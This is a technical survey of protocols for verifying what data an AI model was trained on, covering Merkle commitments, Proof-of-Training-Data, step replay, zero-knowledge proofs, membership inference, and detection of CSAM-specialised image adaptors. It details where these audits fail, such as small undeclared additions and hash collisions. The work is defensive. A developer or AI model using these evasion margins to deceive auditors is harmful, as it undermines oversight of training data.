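The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that photo 3 is in the dataset, it gives the verifier photo 3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the photo to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12, and compares the result with the published root. The other three photos stay private. A tree over a billion files has about 30 levels, so the proof for one file takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with 256-bit hashes.

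A Merkle tree can also help prove that a file is absent. If the file hashes are in numerical order, the developer can show that the two hashes on either side of where the missing one would be are adjacent in the tree. This rules out only an exact copy, because a resized version of an image would have an unrelated hash.

The root doesn't show what the developer did with the files. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that combines a Merkle root over the identifiers of the training documents with commitments to the model's first and last weights and a chain of hashes over the entries made during training. An auditor recomputes the root and the chain and checks that the chain ends at the model in question. The paper states that the ledger does not prove any training step correct. An auditor could therefore detect a record altered afterwards, but not one that was false when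 the developer wrote it.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined the Proof-of-Training-Data problem and proposed a first set of tools for it. A valid protocol must accept an honest developer's account of its data with high probability, and must reject a false account even if the developer uses a lot of computing power to deceive.

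Their work grew out of two earlier ideas. The first, Proof-of-Learning (2021), lets someone show that they trained a model by handing over the intermediate versions saved during training. It guards only against cheats who use less computing power than the original training did, and later researchers found ways to fool it. The second comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes that AI chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. For each snapshot, the developer would have to produce a record of a training run that leads to it. Inspectors could then show that a forbidden run did not happen, in part by establishing which runs did. That is close to what an exclusion claim needs, but the scheme covers only large runs on specialised chips. Shavit acknowledges that it would not catch small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of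 existing models.

In the protocol by Choi and colleagues, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which consists of the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then has to establish that this data produced these checkpoints.

#### A seed computed from the data

A developer could try to work backwards. It could train a model on forbidden data, then look for starting weights near the finished model, or for harmless data in a convenient order, that would seem to lead to the same result. The protocol prevents this by taking both choices away from the developer. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and the seed comes from the data itself:

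s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the items in the dataset and H is a cryptographic hash function. The developer picks the last term, a 32-bit number s_rand, and can change it to run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the training data. They also determine which items the developer must hold out of training for the later tests.

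If the developer changes one bit of one item, the seed changes completely, and so do the starting weights and the training order. The developer doesn't know the weights until it has fixed the data, so it can't design data to push them in a chosen direction. A developer that trains in stages can compute a new seed for each dataset, as long as each dataset is large enough that nobody could try every possible order.

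#### The memorisation test

The verifier still has to check that the developer followed this order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly overfits to the text it has just seen. They measured memorisation of a passage as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on that passage. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 before and after a segment of training, while the loss on one passage drops from 3.18 to 3.05. The passage's memorisation has risen from 0.02 to 0.15. If the transcript is accurate, this jump is largest at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the passage.

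Many passages together are strong evidence, even though each one alone is weak. If the claimed order were false, each passage from the claimed segment would have a 50% chance of showing an above-median jump. The probability that at least 70 of 100 sampled passages would do so by luck is about one in 25,000.

A related test gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The test uses the jump size that 10% of held-out passages fall below. If 4% of the passages from a declared segment fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

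#### Retraining selected segments

The verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next for segments that look suspicious and for some chosen at random. Small random differences introduced by the hardware mean the result never matches the reported checkpoint exactly, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of it.

#### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

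The tests exposed a transcript made by splicing two runs together, because the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. When the researchers hid the jump by inserting fake checkpoints, the fakes failed the memorisation test because they had not come from training.

The new tests are cheap. With 1% of the data sampled, the verifier computes four losses for each sampled item, and each costs about a third as much as a training step on it:

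4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

of the computing power used for training. This leaves out the retraining. Repeating even one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add about 5.6%.

### Why a perceptual hash can't supply the seed

The protocol needs a cryptographic hash of each file for the seed and a perceptual hash for the scan. The seed protects against cheating only if every change to the data alters it, and a perceptual hash function is designed to ignore small changes. If H were PDQ, a developer could compute the seed, look at the starting weights and the order of the data, and then adjust the pixels of its pictures without changing either. With a forced collision, the developer could even replace one picture with a different one.

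This leaves the verifier with two lists of hashes, and the verifier needs evidence that both came from the same files. Otherwise, a developer could commit to its real training data and submit perceptual hashes of a harmless collection. An auditor who can open the files can check this by computing both hashes from each one. Checking only a sample is much weaker. If 1,000 files in a billion have a false perceptual hash and the auditor opens 10,000 at random, the chance of finding any of them is about 1%.

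An honest developer can get this wrong too, because developers often resize or crop pictures before training. The training version of a picture, and its cryptographic hash, may then differ from the scanned version.

### Small additions

For an exclusion claim, the deception that matters most is training on undeclared data in addition to everything the developer declared. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the verifier can test only passages it knows about.

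Retraining can reveal secretly added data if the addition is large enough. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a different source, GitHub. Retraining the segment gave visibly different weights in both cases. The verifier also has to pick the right segment to retrain, but additions of this size left a spike in how far the weights moved, which points to where to look. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations.

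Exclusion claims are usually about amounts far below that. The 5% addition came to about 0.28% of the whole training run, while the links that LAION removed made up about 0.00004% of its dataset. That share is roughly 7,000 times smaller, though the comparison is inexact because the first percentage is of tokens and the second is of pictures. The protocol could expose a developer that had trained on a substantially different dataset, but it would almost certainly miss one that had secretly added a few thousand pictures.

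The protocol has other limits. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data comes from the model's own attempts, so nobody can hash it in advance. The verifier sees the developer's data, weights and code, although Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

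The experiments covered only language models. Choi and colleagues note that the memorisation tests may need adjusting for models that go through a smaller dataset many times, such as image generators. Perceptual hashes are mainly useful for pictures, so the best-developed way to check a dataset and the best-known way to tie it to a model have been tested on different kinds of data.

### Replaying a random sample of steps

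Several later protocols rely on repeating the training rather than on statistics. Srivastava and colleagues proposed optimistic verifiable training in 2024, in which the developer's result stands unless an auditor repeats the training and gets a different one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises this method for still needing a third party able to repeat the run. Few organisations could do that for the largest models.

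In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the work by checking single steps. During training, their software records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with a hash of the batch of data used. The records form a signed chain, so removing or reordering one later breaks the chain. The software also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check whether the recorded data produces the recorded change. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

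Liu and Sharma also compared their system with the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues, and found that those tests detected added data poorly. Choi and colleagues had reported the same weakness in their memorisation test in 2023, and proposed retraining as the remedy. Liu and Sharma's system spreads replays over the whole run, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which segment to repeat.

A verifier can query the records to confirm whether or not a given sample was used. This is the closest any of these protocols comes to checking an exclusion claim directly. But the hashes match only exact fragments, so a query for a listed picture would miss a resized copy unless the verifier could also run a perceptual hash on the recorded data.

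Rare additions are again the weak point. If the software replays each step with a probability of 1%, and k steps used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If a verifier replays a random 1% of training steps, it has about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 undeclared steps. That chance reaches 99% only when there are about 460 undeclared steps. The verifier would miss a single undeclared step 99% of the time, and one step can include a lot of material. In the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues, each step processed 491,520 tokens, about the length of several novels. The verifier can demand more replays, but it would have to replay nearly all the steps to catch a single dishonest one reliably.

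Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection, which is fair for their purpose. They wanted to catch amounts of data large enough to poison a model, meaning to change its behaviour in a way an attacker wants. But an exclusion claim is false even if the forbidden material has no measurable effect on the model.

The system also depends on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge, copy or modify this program. Their formal proofs rely instead on a slower cryptographic method that doesn't need this assumption. An outsider should trust the practical version only as far as the program can withstand a determined developer, which the experiments didn't test.

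### Proofs that keep the data private

A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that training on a committed dataset produced a committed model, and the verifier would see neither. Unlike replaying a sample of training steps, the proof would cover every step.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a protocol for proving that a model was fine-tuned on a committed dataset. The developer commits to its training examples with a Merkle tree. A shared seed determines which examples go into each batch, so the verifier can recompute the selection. For every step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed data and that the update followed the agreed procedure, then combines the proofs into a single short one. To limit the computation required, the protocol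 covers only training that leaves most of the model unchanged, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, whose second stage suits exclusion claims. In the first stage, the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. In the second, auditors can ask for the result of a function they choose. That function could compare the dataset with a hash list, and the result would then apply to the same data that produced the model. This would close the gap between the two lists of hashes described above.

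Step-by-step proofs of training take too long to be practical for large language models with current techniques, according to Liang and colleagues. They report that one system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about half a year.

Proving a narrower claim takes less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of these systems, distinguishes proofs of every arithmetic operation in training from proofs of one property of the trained model. The system by Liang and colleagues produces the second kind. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer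 can't adjust the model to the test. For the operations the prototype covers, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

The paper's method guarantees that the model under test is the one the developer committed to, which any test on a finished model needs. Despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title, it doesn't show which data the developer used, because two models trained on different datasets could both pass.

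### Signed statements about the data

Software companies already sign statements about how they built a program. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes the same for AI models. The developer would sign a statement of how the model was made, including the versions and hashes of its datasets, the training code and the random seeds. The statement would also contain a hash of the finished model, so that nobody could reuse the statement for a different model. An automatic gate would check the signatures before a model enters a company's systems, and would block or quarantine any model with missing evidence. This is a position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate.

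A signature establishes who made a statement and which files it covers, but not whether the statement is true. A developer that hides a dataset can still sign an incomplete list. The benefit is more legal than technical, because if evidence of other data emerges later, the developer can't claim it meant another model or an earlier version of the dataset. Signing also takes little enough computation to use for every model, unlike any of the proof systems.

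### Membership inference

All of these methods need the developer to keep records during training. If a model was trained without these records, outsiders have to look for traces of the data in the model itself.

Membership inference tries to tell whether a particular item was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen training item above a randomly chosen item from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

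Some early results looked impressive because of flaws in the test data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from after 2023 as non-training items. A word-counting program that did not use the model correctly identified 94.7% of the training items and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones.

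Wang, Wang and colleagues removed this flaw by using models whose developers had published the exact, shuffled order of the training data. They took a checkpoint saved during training and compared text sampled from all the data before it with text sampled from the data after it. Because the order was random, the two groups differed only in whether the checkpoint had been trained on them. The researchers ran six published tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none scored significantly above 0.5.

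*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results from 18 tests on the open OLMo 2 models, with the best tests averaging 0.68. One of them, Zlib, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. Its scores depended heavily on which stage of training the text came from.

| Model size | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training |
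|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 13 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the high mid-training scores to the type of data rather than the training stage, because selected mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. The two studies largely agree on the broad web data used in pre-training, where scores are close to 0.5. Shi and colleagues also found that a test's score could shift by as much as 0.42 when the training items differed from the others in style or date. A verifier can seldom rule out such differences, because it doesn't know the rest of the training data.

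A negative result from such a test is almost no evidence that a text was absent from the training data. In the most sensitive result that Wang, Wang and colleagues found, on the smallest model, the test flagged 2.5% of training items and 1% of the others. If a verifier starts with a 50% probability that a text was in the data and this test doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to 49.6%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues mention a more powerful test. In recent work by Hayes and colleagues, membership inference succeeded even for pre-training data, but it required training many additional models for comparison. That approach might suit a court case about one important text better than a search for millions of listed items.

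Both benchmarks cover only language models. Images would pose a further practical problem, because the test has to run the model on the image itself, and a hash isn't enough. A verifier with only a list of CSAM hashes would need the original images, which almost nobody may lawfully hold.

### Marking data in advance

Data-use auditing addresses the lack of a fair comparison by setting one up before training. An owner makes two slightly different versions of each item, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other secret. If a model later favours the published versions, it is easy to rule out chance. With 20 items, the probability that a model favours every published version by luck is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

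This can give a photographer or a publisher strong evidence that a developer used their work, but it is much less useful for showing that a developer excluded particular material. It is too late to mark abuse images that have circulated for years, and nobody should publish new hazardous material to track it. A model that shows no preference may also have been trained on the items without memorising them.

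### Testing image models without producing images

Developers usually test a model for a harmful ability by asking it for harmful output. For CSAM, this is illegal in the United States, whatever the tester's purpose. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that produces no images. It examines LoRA adaptors, which are small files of added weights that specialise an image generator in a subject or style. People share hundreds of thousands of these files.

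The method, Gaussian probing, works as follows.

1. The software adds the adaptor to the original image generator and feeds in random noise instead of a prompt.
2. The model processes the noise in its usual series of steps, and the software records the activity in some of its inner layers but never turns the result into a picture.
3. The software averages these recordings over many samples of noise, which gives a profile of how the adaptor changes the model.
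4. A classifier, trained on the profiles of adaptors whose purpose is known, estimates whether someone made the new one with harmless pictures, adult pornography or CSAM.

The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, had access to CSAM adaptors through authorised organisations and handled no abuse images. The test recognised all 18 CSAM adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1. It wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless adaptors for the first two models and 4.2% for FLUX.1.

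Zewe announced the technique for MIT in July 2026, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The announcement, which WebWire also carried, gives the accuracy as 100 percent, but Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading their results as near-perfect detection in real use. Even after 18 successes in 18 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%, and after 74 in 74 it could be as high as 4% (the upper ends of 95% confidence ranges). A false alarm rate of 1% would also produce 1,000 wrong flags among 100,000 harmless adaptors.

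The announcement also repeats the mistake, described earlier, of treating all of NCMEC's AI-related reports from 2025 as reports of AI-generated CSAM.

Two other groups are working on the same problem. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) presents a method that identifies an adaptor's purpose from its weights without running the model, which takes even less computing power. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that rescaling the weights can easily disrupt some tests based on raw weights. When they rescaled adaptors for adult pornography and harmless subjects, the AUC of a weight-based classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while that of Gaussian probing did not fall. They tested a simpler way of reading the weights, so their result may not apply to the newer method. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several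 kinds of evidence, including the weights, and leaves controlled experiments to future work.

These tests can give a hosting site good reason to remove an adaptor, but they don't test an exclusion claim, because they detect that someone specialised a model in a kind of content, not that a particular picture was in its data. Suriyakumar and colleagues limit their claim to adaptors made directly from such content, and leave out harmful abilities that arise from combining several adaptors. The tests also use an original model as the baseline for comparison. If a few thousand abuse images were among the billions of pictures used to train that original, there would be no adaptor to examine, and the tests would treat the model as normal.
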